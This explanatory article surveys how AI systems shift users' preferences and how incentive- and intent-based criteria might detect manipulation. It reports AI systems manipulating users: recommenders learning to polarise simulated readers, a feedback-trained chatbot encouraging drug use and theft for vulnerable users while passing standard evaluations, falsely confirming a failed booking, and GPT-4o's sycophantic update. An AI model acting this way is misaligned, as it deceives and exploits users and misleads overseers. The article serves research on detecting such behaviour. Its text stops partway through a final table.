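# Operational criteria for detecting manipulative preference change by AI systems

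## What manipulative preference change is and what a test for it must do

Manipulative preference change is a change in what a person wants that another party brings about by improper means. AI systems have made it a practical concern because they now choose much of what people watch and read, and also talk with them. A viewer can come to like a kind of video because a service kept offering it, and someone who talks with a chatbot every evening can come to want its company. Many of these changes are harmless, and some are ones people seek out. Operational criteria are attempts to define which changes count as manipulation, in terms that an engineer, an auditor or a court could check. No definition is generally accepted yet.

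### Preferences and how a system shifts them

A preference is what a person would choose or value among options at a given time. Nobody observes it directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and each item of content as a list $x_t$ of the same length. The item's value to the user is $u_t^T x_t$, the sum of the products of matching entries, which is large when the item suits her. A recommender, a system that selects which items a user sees, has a record of what it offered and what she picked but no access to $u_t$, so its designers must infer her preferences from her picks. A preference shift is a change in $u_t$ over time, and it is "induced" when the system's behaviour caused it.

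Companies train recommenders to increase engagement, meaning responses such as clicks and watch time. Myopic training counts only the immediate response, while long-horizon training counts the total over many steps. Long-horizon training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward.

To see why the difference matters, suppose a video service has ten slots to fill for one user. Her probability of clicking a documentary stays at 0.5. Her probability of clicking an outrage clip starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 each time the service shows her one, up to 0.9.

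| Slot | Chance she clicks, if every slot holds an outrage clip | Expected clicks so far, outrage | Expected clicks so far, documentaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6.9 | 5.0 |

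Given these probabilities, a myopic recommender offers a documentary in the first slot, because the chance of a click is 0.5 rather than 0.3. Documentaries don't change her tastes, so it makes the same choice in all ten slots, for a total of 5.0 expected clicks. Ten outrage clips yield 6.9. They get fewer expected clicks than documentaries in the first two slots, but their total catches up by the fifth and is higher from then on. No mixture does better (nine clips and one documentary yield 6.5). Long-horizon training therefore favours changing her preferences. She began by preferring documentaries and ends with a 0.9 chance of clicking an outrage clip, but the engagement metric records only the extra clicks. As Carroll and colleagues (2022) point out, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well, so long as she stayed engaged.

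Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a closely related simulation with political content. They used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each available action. It consistently learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations and then serve them content that matched the views it had induced. The simulation is far smaller than any real platform, and Kasirzadeh and Evans had to assume that exposure changes opinion, but it does show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds this strategy when it exists.

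### How it happens without a designer's intent

The engineer in the example asked for clicks over ten slots and could have done so without ever thinking about outrage. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) says that one of the original motives for long-horizon training was to reduce clickbait.

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings, which can produce the same result because training reinforces whatever is rated well, including flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been safety-trained and mostly behaved well at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use or theft when a user hoped to hear that,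 because such users rated encouragement highly. In one setting, only 2% of the users were open to this influence, and the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The users were played by other language models, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people rate chatbots this way.

A milder case soon occurred in a deployed system. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as unintended. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in its early assessment OpenAI thought this signal had probably made the problem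 worse. The account describes the model's behaviour but includes no measurement of whether users' preferences changed.

Language models can also learn manipulation by imitation, without any reward. They train on novels and internet text, which contain plenty of manipulation, and Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that a suitable prompt can elicit it. Filtering the training text is hard because much manipulation is subtle.

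*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's warmth changes what people want. The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning warm, self-disclosing and ready to simulate emotion. At the end of the month, participants who had used the warmer versions scored 5.83 points higher, on a 100-point scale, for wanting to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used the colder versions. This was even though the warm versions' lead in how engaging people found them had fallen from 11 points to 4. In a companion study, a single conversation had no detectable effect on the desire for AI companionship a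 month later. The researchers set the warmth by hand, so the trial is not evidence that ordinary training produces it, but developers commonly collect approval ratings in single interactions, which is when the warm versions appealed most.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The example of a traveller asking a chatbot to book a flight to New York can illustrate all four terms. The definitions mostly follow *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper.

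Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence openly and leaves the person to weigh them. For example, the chatbot shows the traveller a storm forecast and suggests flying on Friday.

Manipulation influences a person by bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot whose booking had failed learned to ask whether New York was such a good idea in this weather. This helped it avoid the bad rating it tended to get when it admitted an error.

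Deception deliberately causes a false belief. The same training also taught the chatbot to report that the booking had gone through.

Coercion takes away a person's options without impairing her reasoning. For example, a booking site that a traveller depends on might hide every flight except the one that earns the site the most commission.

Both Akbulut and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues (2023) class deception as a special case of manipulation, since true statements can manipulate too. For example, someone could keep a friend off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. The line between manipulation and other kinds of influence is less clear. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to a lung give most viewers no new information, yet most people would hesitate to call them manipulative. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) describes how philosophers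 have disagreed over whether manipulation is essentially trickery or non-coercive pressure, and the tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) include both exaggeration and inducing guilt. All four terms describe how influence works, and that influence may change a belief, an action or a preference. A false booking confirmation, for example, changes what a traveller believes but not which flight she wants.

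### What a usable test must do

The arithmetic is the same if algebra lessons replace the outrage clips in the example. A student clicks on the lessons with probability 0.3 at first, and this rises to 0.9 because each lesson makes the next one easier. Long-horizon training favours the lessons for the same reason it favours the clips. Carroll and colleagues (2023) use a similar case, a system that orders maths exercises, and observe that it would be useless if it did not change its students. A test must separate manipulation from this kind of learning, which requires more information than the click record.

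A test must also allow for ordinary change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and reserves concern for large or rapid shifts that the system mainly drives, especially those that leave the person worse off. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) distinguishes changes in who uses a platform from changes in individual users' tastes, and either can move a platform-wide average. Suppose half of a service's users click outrage clips at a rate of 0.3 and half at 0.9, for an average of 0.6. If the first half leaves, the average rises to 0.9 even though nobody's preferences have changed.

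A usable test must also rely on data that someone can obtain. One earlier proposal, which Carroll and colleagues (2023) criticise, counts any significant change in preference as manipulation, so it would include the algebra lessons. Even this simple rule requires estimating people's preferences. When those preferences can't be observed directly, *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing the choices people make in one fixed situation. The video service could offer its user the same choice between the documentary and the outrage clip before and after a period of recommendations. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison because platforms keep their recommenders proprietary. When Twitter published parts of its algorithm, it withheld the model weights, which an audit for manipulation would have needed most.

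Researchers can sometimes test a feed's effects without the platform's cooperation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a setting that let users of X choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In 2023 they paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved an index of policy attitudes and views on current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people already on the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect, so an auditor who tested only that change would have missed the algorithm's influence. Partisanship did not move significantly in either group. The researchers attribute part of the asymmetry to activist accounts that users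 began to follow under the algorithm and kept following afterwards. Momentary reactions are easier to measure than lasting shifts, but they are a poor substitute. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that posts from an engagement-based timeline left readers feeling worse about their political opponents than posts in chronological order did, but that it is unclear whether ranking algorithms have lasting effects on attitudes.

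The test must also resist gaming. When developers train or select models against a score, they end up with models that score well, whether or not those models manipulate users. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often looked no worse than the originals on standard evaluations for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they hope to hear). Mixing safety data into the training improved the evaluation results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Manipulation is even harder to detect when a model targets only vulnerable users. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who samples 50 at random has a 36% chance of drawing none of them. At OpenAI, the trial release to a small group of users also looked good, because the company judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had also added to the training signal.

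The test must also work without proof of what the designers intended. If manipulation can emerge from a reward for clicks, users' tastes may change even when the company's emails contain no plan to make users angry. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already allows for this. It prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative practices, and a practice can qualify if its objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary of the official guidance.

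### Four axes and a fifth approach

Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort the existing definitions along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if changing the person would raise its score in training; in the running example, the change is worth 1.9 expected clicks. Researchers often analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs that link a system's decisions to the quantity it is optimising. A system has intent if planning to change the person best explains how it acts, which does not imply that it is conscious. Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Harm is whether she ends up worse off than she otherwise would have been, and proposals to penalise some preference shifts during training are based on this idea.

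A fifth approach, from Akbulut and colleagues, directly measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much people's beliefs or actions change after talking with it (efficacy). In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so evaluators who take this approach have to measure both.

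## The view that manipulation lies in what training rewards

The video service in the example stands to gain 1.9 expected clicks by changing its user's tastes. An engineer can work this out before anyone trains the recommender, if they know roughly how viewers respond to outrage clips and that the company will score the recommender on total clicks. This is the main advantage of looking for manipulation in incentives. The engineer doesn't need to know what the trained system computes internally or decide whether documentaries are better for people than outrage clips.

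*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, argues that removing an incentive can also prevent forms of manipulation that nobody has thought of. A designer who wanted to forbid manipulation directly would have to list its forms, but if a recommender gains nothing by changing people, training won't push it towards any of them. The paper generally favours removing the incentive to change preferences over adding an incentive to preserve them, because people should remain free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

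Carroll and colleagues (2023) don't think incentives are enough to define manipulation, but they expect incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice.

### Causal influence diagrams

Whether a recommender can gain from changing someone depends on what causes what. A causal influence diagram shows this as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and no loops. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws one for a system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Adapted to the video service, the diagram has five nodes.

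| Node | Kind | Meaning | Arrows come from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tastes | Structure | What she likes before the session | Nothing in the diagram |
| Estimate of her tastes | Structure | What the service has inferred from past clicks | Original tastes |
| Items shown | Decision | The ten items the recommender picks | Estimate of her tastes |
| Influenced tastes | Structure | What she likes as the session goes on | Original tastes, items shown |
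| Clicks | Utility | The total that training maximises | Items shown, influenced tastes |

The recommender directly sets only the decision node. The utility node represents the quantity it optimises, and structure nodes represent everything else that matters, whether or not the recommender can observe it. An arrow into the decision node shows what information the recommender has when it chooses, which here is only an estimate of the user's tastes.

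### The instrumental control incentive

The items affect clicks directly, because she clicks on what suits her. They also affect clicks by changing what suits her. An instrumental control incentive on her tastes exists when this indirect effect makes a difference to the total. Everitt and colleagues define it formally for a variable $X$. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

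$$\mathbb{E}[U(\pi^*, X_d) \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U(\pi^*, X) \mid o]$$

An optimal policy $\pi^*$ is a decision rule that achieves the highest expected utility. $U(\pi^*, X)$ is the utility when the recommender follows that policy and $X$ responds to it as usual. $o$ is the information available when the decision is made. $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the recommender follows its optimal policy but $X$ turns out as though the recommender had chosen $d$.

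The definition covers a single decision, so the choice of all ten items counts as one here. The best choice is ten outrage clips, with 6.9 expected clicks. The alternative $d$ is ten documentaries. If the user watched the outrage clips with the tastes she would have had after the documentaries, her chance of clicking would stay at 0.3 throughout, and the expected total would fall to 3.0. The two totals differ, so the incentive exists. Showing outrage clips instead of documentaries gains the recommender only 1.9 expected clicks, but 3.9 of the 6.9 depend on changing her tastes.

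Suppose training counts only the user's click on the current item. Any change the item makes to her tastes comes too late to influence that click, so training no longer rewards shifting her tastes.

Engineers rarely have numbers this exact, but they can answer part of the question from the graph alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that an instrumental control incentive on a variable is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. For the video service, such a path runs from the items shown, through her influenced tastes, to clicks. No such path passes through her original tastes, because the recommender cannot alter them.

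The test is more informative when it finds no path, because then no set of numbers could produce the incentive. Finding a path shows only that some set of numbers would produce it. For example, if her chance of clicking an outrage clip could never rise above 0.4, the arrows would be the same, but documentaries would be the best choice in every slot and the system would gain nothing by changing her tastes.

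Everitt and colleagues also use the diagram to redesign the recommender. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of the user's actual clicks. In the example, a model of her original tastes would predict 0.5 clicks for each documentary and 0.3 for each outrage clip, however many clips she had already watched, so ten documentaries would score 5.0 and ten clips 3.0. To keep the influence of earlier posts out of the predictions, Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered individually.

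Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if someone becomes interested in politics of her own accord, a recommender tied to an old model of her will keep showing her very little political content. To avoid this, designers would need to know how people's interests change without the recommender, and how to update the model without including changes the recommender caused. A related approach, path-specific objectives, trains the system as though its choices had no effect on selected parts of the user's state.

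### Incentives that training hides or reveals

Krueger et al. show that the protection from myopic training, which seems to be a simpler solution, can fail even when the reward doesn't change.

"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies changes in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. Suppose a company judges a recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict, whether by changing their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones. Not all such shifts are bad, since an effective collision alarm will make collisions rarer in its own data.

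An incentive is *present*, in their terms, if the behaviour would improve performance. Training *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and otherwise hides it. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the video example, the extra clicks over the session are still available when training is myopic, so the incentive is present but hidden. A change in the training method might reveal it.

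This is hard to check in real systems, because a learner may miss an incentive through bad luck or lack of capacity. Krueger and his co-authors therefore built two "unit tests", problems so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the supervised-learning test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected error on the current step. A prediction above 0.5 for one number adds at least 0.25 to that error, measured as squared error, but reduces the error on the next step by removing the other number's random variation. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes these high predictions.

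The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected on the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at once and costs a full point on the next step. A learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −1/2. The training counts only immediate reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect, and cooperation is the failure. (Cooperating corresponds to showing the first outrage clip, which gives up clicks now for more clicks later.)

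Ordinary learners almost never failed either test. Krueger and his co-authors then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Failures became frequent, especially with large populations and short intervals.

The payoffs in the dilemma help explain why. The outer procedure compared learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. By then, several steps had passed, and a steady cooperator was earning 0 while a steady defector was earning −1/2, so the procedure copied the cooperator. Each learner still trained only for immediate reward, but selection favoured those that gave up immediate reward for higher reward later.

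Learners sometimes failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and his co-authors suspect this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous step and is receiving the benefit. They found the same problem in Q-learning with no outer procedure. When set to value only immediate reward, the algorithm learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. It did so only from a contrived starting point and otherwise always defected, but the result shows that setting an algorithm to be myopic doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

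Companies that don't use population-based training may still have an outer loop of this kind. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that a firm could be selecting for long-term manipulation if it repeatedly retrains and tunes a short-term recommender and keeps whatever raises profits.

Krueger and his co-authors next simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Whenever the recommender put an article at the top for one type of reader, that type became more interested in the article's topic. Readers also became more or less likely to use the service, depending on how well the article suited them. The experiment had 20 learners and 20 trials, each run with and without population-based training.

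The recommenders with population-based training became accurate faster, and they changed readers' interests faster and further. The mix of readers also shifted faster, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps. Some shift was inevitable because the simulation made interest rise with exposure, so the relevant comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Population-based training produced more shift than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only the stronger recommenders could exploit the incentive. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, including one that made the mix of readers change faster than their interests.

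As a remedy, the paper proposes context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. In the video example, the recommender that showed the first outrage clip would move on to another user, and a different recommender would collect the later clicks, so influencing a user to get more clicks later would help a competitor.

Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to near the level of ordinary learners and eliminated the Q-learning failures. The main exception was a population of ten learners with a one-step interval, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the speed or size of the shift under population-based training, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the news service became less alike as their readers changed, so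 a recommender moved from one copy could be badly suited to the next. Real users differ from the start, so the news result is probably the better guide to what would happen on a platform.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans applied the same diagrams to recommenders that already train over long horizons. Their first diagram follows the standard setup of the problem, with nodes at each step for the state (a record of recent recommendations and clicks), the recommendation and the reward. Every path from a recommendation to a reward passes only through this record, as the designers intend.

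Their objection uses an example of two students. Alice and Bob have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another node, $\theta^T$, for the interests that the click record doesn't capture. Recommendations can change these interests, which affect later clicks. A path now runs from the recommendation through $\theta^T$ and the click record to the reward, so the graphical test finds an instrumental control incentive.

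Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" when the recommender can raise its expected reward by influencing users' interests. They say a trained recommender *exploits* tampering if the same training process, run in a world where recommendations have no effect on users' interests, would produce a recommender that makes a different choice in at least one situation. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, but not on a real platform, because they can't switch off the effect of its recommendations.

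The simulation gave each user 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. A "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking either of the other kinds. Showing this user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one therefore reduced expected clicks by 0.3. But showing partisan users an article from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a limit of 0.75. With 15 recommendations left, raising the strong-left user's chance from 0.4 to 0.75 adds 5.25 expected clicks.

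The recommender trained on five such users, and Kasirzadeh and Evans evaluated it over 10,000 sessions with each. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of a session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise in the simulation, it recommended what he already liked. It used the same strategy with users it hadn't been trained on.

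A crude alternative did about as well by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking to whichever source had received the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy, although a safer one was available for similar reward. The result also suggests that this recommender could have given up the polarising strategy without losing much reward.

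### Evidence from deployed chatbots

Since these simulations, the clearest evidence about training incentives has come from chatbots. OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account a few days later, the company said the update had combined a new reward signal from users' ratings with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

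This episode supports the incentive view fairly well. It was possible to see before launch that the chatbot's replies could affect users' feelings about them, and so whether users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI's other checks did worse. It had no launch test for sycophancy, and its existing tests of behaviour generally looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable trial.

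A diagram of GPT-4o's training wouldn't have been enough to reveal the problem. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to shape earlier models too, and the problem seems to have come from how much weight the ratings had relative to the other signals. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical test can't compare the strength of different incentives. An engineer who applied it to GPT-4o would have found the same path in the diagram whether the ratings made up 1% of the reward or 50%.

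OpenAI's planned remedy was to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This might help, since people may tire of flattery. But it also lengthens the horizon, the change that made showing outrage clips more rewarding in the video example, and a chatbot could raise long-term satisfaction by making people more dependent on its approval. A short horizon doesn't rule out manipulation either. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to encourage drug use and theft was rated on single replies, so manipulation that is rewarded immediately needs no long-term plan. Myopic training can hide the incentive to manipulate only if the reward comes later.

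Researchers disagree about how much of chatbots' sycophancy comes from training on ratings of their replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a two-stage mechanism. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. Suppose that when a user states something false, raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user in 55 of every 100 comparisons. A reward model that fits these comparisons will score agreement slightly higher than correction. A chatbot then trained hard to maximise this score may agree nearly every time, which greatly amplifies the raters' small bias. The paper proves under what conditions such a bias will make the learned reward favour agreement over correctness.

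Whether raters have this bias is a separate question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human judgements, one of which yielded 32,891 pairwise comparisons. Raters often preferred replies that agreed with the user when the user was right, but their preference for agreement depended on the claim. This weakens the simple explanation that people reward flattery. The ratings could still encourage flattery, because a chatbot trained mostly on cases where the user is right might learn that agreement is generally rewarded.

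*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three language model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. It used separate tests for factual questions, matters of opinion and social situations. On the factual test, sycophancy was already high in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. The preference-alignment stages, which train a model towards replies marked as preferred, raised the scores modestly or not at all. The paper doesn't find these stages primarily responsible for any kind of sycophancy it measured.

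These results are compatible with OpenAI's account. The preferences used to train those three families may not have come from people, let alone from ChatGPT users clicking thumbs-up, and a developer can give that kind of feedback more weight. But the base models' scores weaken the inference that a chatbot flatters people because it was rewarded for pleasing them. None of this work measures whether users' preferences changed.

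### Where incentives and manipulation come apart

The problem extends beyond base models to any language model that picks up manipulation by imitation. Such a model's training score depends on how well it predicts the text, and its output cannot change the score by influencing a person, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The training does reward manipulative text wherever such text is the right prediction, but finding this requires inspecting the training data. Carroll and colleagues (2023) conclude that an analysis of incentives has to cover the whole training set-up and not just the objective.

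The graphical test also finds incentives nobody would want to remove, such as the one behind the algebra lessons. The problem is worse with chatbots, because a good answer to a history question also gets its thumbs-up by changing what the user believes. Carroll and colleagues (2023) knew of no work that had applied the diagrams to language models. In a diagram of a chatbot trained on user ratings, almost everything useful the chatbot does would lie on a path through the user's mind.

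The result of the graphical test also depends on what the modeller includes in the diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans draw two diagrams of the same recommender, which differ only in whether they include a node for the user's unrecorded interests. The test finds an incentive to influence those interests only when the node is included, so a company that modelled its system in the standard way, without the node, would find none. Modellers must also decide which mental states need separate nodes. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, which is convenient for a simulation. But a designer who wants a news service to inform people without changing their values needs separate nodes for beliefs and values, and it isn't obvious where one ends and the other begins. Carroll and colleagues (2023) add that an AI system may represent the world in terms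 that don't match human categories at all, so its behaviour might not look like planning to influence someone, even if that is the result.

The arrows in a causal diagram can be wrong as well as the nodes. Everitt and colleagues note that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, though some of these follow from how engineers build the system. Others depend on how much power the system has over people. A chatbot that can't change anyone's mind gains nothing by trying, but a more persuasive successor with the same reward might gain something, so an incentive analysis done before the upgrade would be out of date.

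Finally, a system may never act on its incentive. In the news simulation, less accurate recommenders showed no sign of exploiting their incentive, and 20 of the 30 Q-learning runs ended in the intended behaviour. Limited data or too little training can have the same effect. This matters more to an auditor deciding whether a particular system has manipulated anyone than to an engineer deciding whether a design is risky. For the auditor, Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that a notion of intent could help identify systems that reliably act on their incentives.

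## The view that manipulation requires intent

While a recommender is learning, it picks some items at random to find out how people respond. Suppose the video service tosses a coin to decide whether to show an outrage clip in each of the ten slots. The user will see about five outrage clips, which is enough to raise her chance of clicking one from 0.3 to 0.8. A recommender that planned over all ten slots would have raised it to 0.9. An auditor who looked only at her tastes would see nearly the same change in both cases, and if the company scores both recommenders on total clicks, they have the same incentive to change her tastes.

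If manipulation requires intent, only the planning recommender manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues (2023) want to distinguish systems that influence people by chance from systems whose influence is part of a systematic pattern aimed at some result. The distinction doesn't make the outcome any better for the user, but it helps predict what will happen next. The coin-tossing recommender may show the next user mostly documentaries, while the planning one will treat everyone with tastes like hers the same way for as long as doing so gains clicks.

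### Comparing what a system did with what it would have done

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did if doing so had not affected whether the outcome occurred. They make this precise using the agent's "epistemic state", which consists of the probabilities it assigns to different ways the world might work and the utility it attaches to each possible result. They also assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, so anyone with this information can calculate what it would have done.

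If outrage clips had no effect on the user's tastes, the video service's recommender would have shown her ten documentaries instead, because they would earn more expected clicks than ten outrage clips (5.0 against 3.0). The recommender therefore intends to change her tastes.

The result is different for a user whose chance of clicking an outrage clip starts at 0.6. He is already more likely to click a clip than a documentary, so the recommender would show him ten clips whether or not they changed him. The clips still raise his chance of clicking one to 0.9, but as a side effect.

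In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome, which requires that outcome to be among the best the agent's policy could lead to. Suppose a recommender gets its highest possible watch time when viewers fall asleep with the app running, which sometimes happens but which nothing it shows can cause. The definition implies that the recommender intends the watch time from sleeping viewers, but not the watch time its own choices bring about.

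Ward and colleagues ask instead what would happen if the outcome were guaranteed. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow if she would no longer bother to water them once their growth was certain. In a slightly simplified form, a system that follows policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

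The left-hand side is the expected utility of what the system does, and the right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when $Y$ turns out as it would have under $\pi$.

In the example, the left-hand side is the 6.9 expected clicks from ten outrage clips. The right-hand side assumes that the user's tastes shift as though she had watched ten outrage clips, whatever she actually sees. The recommender could then show documentaries in the first two slots, where her chance of clicking is 0.5 for each documentary, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for the clips, and show clips in the other eight. This earns 7.2 expected clicks, so the condition holds. The first two clips earn fewer expected clicks than documentaries would, and the recommender shows them because they change her tastes. For the user who starts at 0.6, clips earn more expected clicks than documentaries in every slot even when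 the shift is guaranteed, so no alternative does as well and the condition fails.

In the full definition, $Y$ can contain several outcomes, because an agent may have several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. A donor might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill. But $Y$ must contain nothing superfluous, or the charity's newsletter, which she also receives, would count as something she intended. Ward and colleagues apply the same rule to circumstances, which excludes the sleeping viewer.

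They also prove that intent requires the same path in a causal diagram as an instrumental control incentive, so a diagram can rule out intent but can't establish it.

### Conditions from criminal law

Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) models its definitions on criminal law. Carroll and colleagues (2023) summarise his basic definition as four conditions that must all hold.

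| Condition | In the video service |
| --- | --- |
| The system had alternatives | It could have shown documentaries |
| It can observe when the result occurs | It never sees her tastes, but it can see that she clicks more of the clips |
| It foresees that its action causes the result | It predicts more clicks on later clips after showing her earlier ones |
| The result benefits it | The change is worth 1.9 expected clicks |

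Carroll and colleagues think the first two are easy to establish. The others would be easier to check with access to the system's utility function and its model of the world.

According to Ward and colleagues, Ashton also requires that intent not depend on success. A recommender that shows a viewer clips in order to change his tastes intends to change them, even if they can't be changed. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this attempted manipulation.

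Lawyers also recognise oblique intent, which covers the foreseen side effects of what someone directly intends. In the standard example, a man bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't need the passengers to die, but he knows they will. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) proposes a way to add this category to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's framework. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as a side effect of their actions than by directly intending them.

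Ward and colleagues restrict their definition to direct intent, so it does not cover the change in the user who starts at 0.6. A definition that included oblique intent would cover that change if the recommender could foresee it. But it would also cover a viewer who asks for cookery videos and predictably grows fonder of cooking, so an auditor who includes oblique intent needs another way to tell the two cases apart.

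### The adaptation test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The same comparison can test whether a system is trying to influence something in particular, much as Kasirzadeh and Evans use it to decide whether a recommender exploits user tampering. For the video service, the test compares what the recommender shows now with what it would show if outrage clips no longer changed the user.

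| Recommender | Shows when clips change her tastes | Shows when they don't | Adapts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on total clicks over ten slots | Ten clips | Ten documentaries | Yes |
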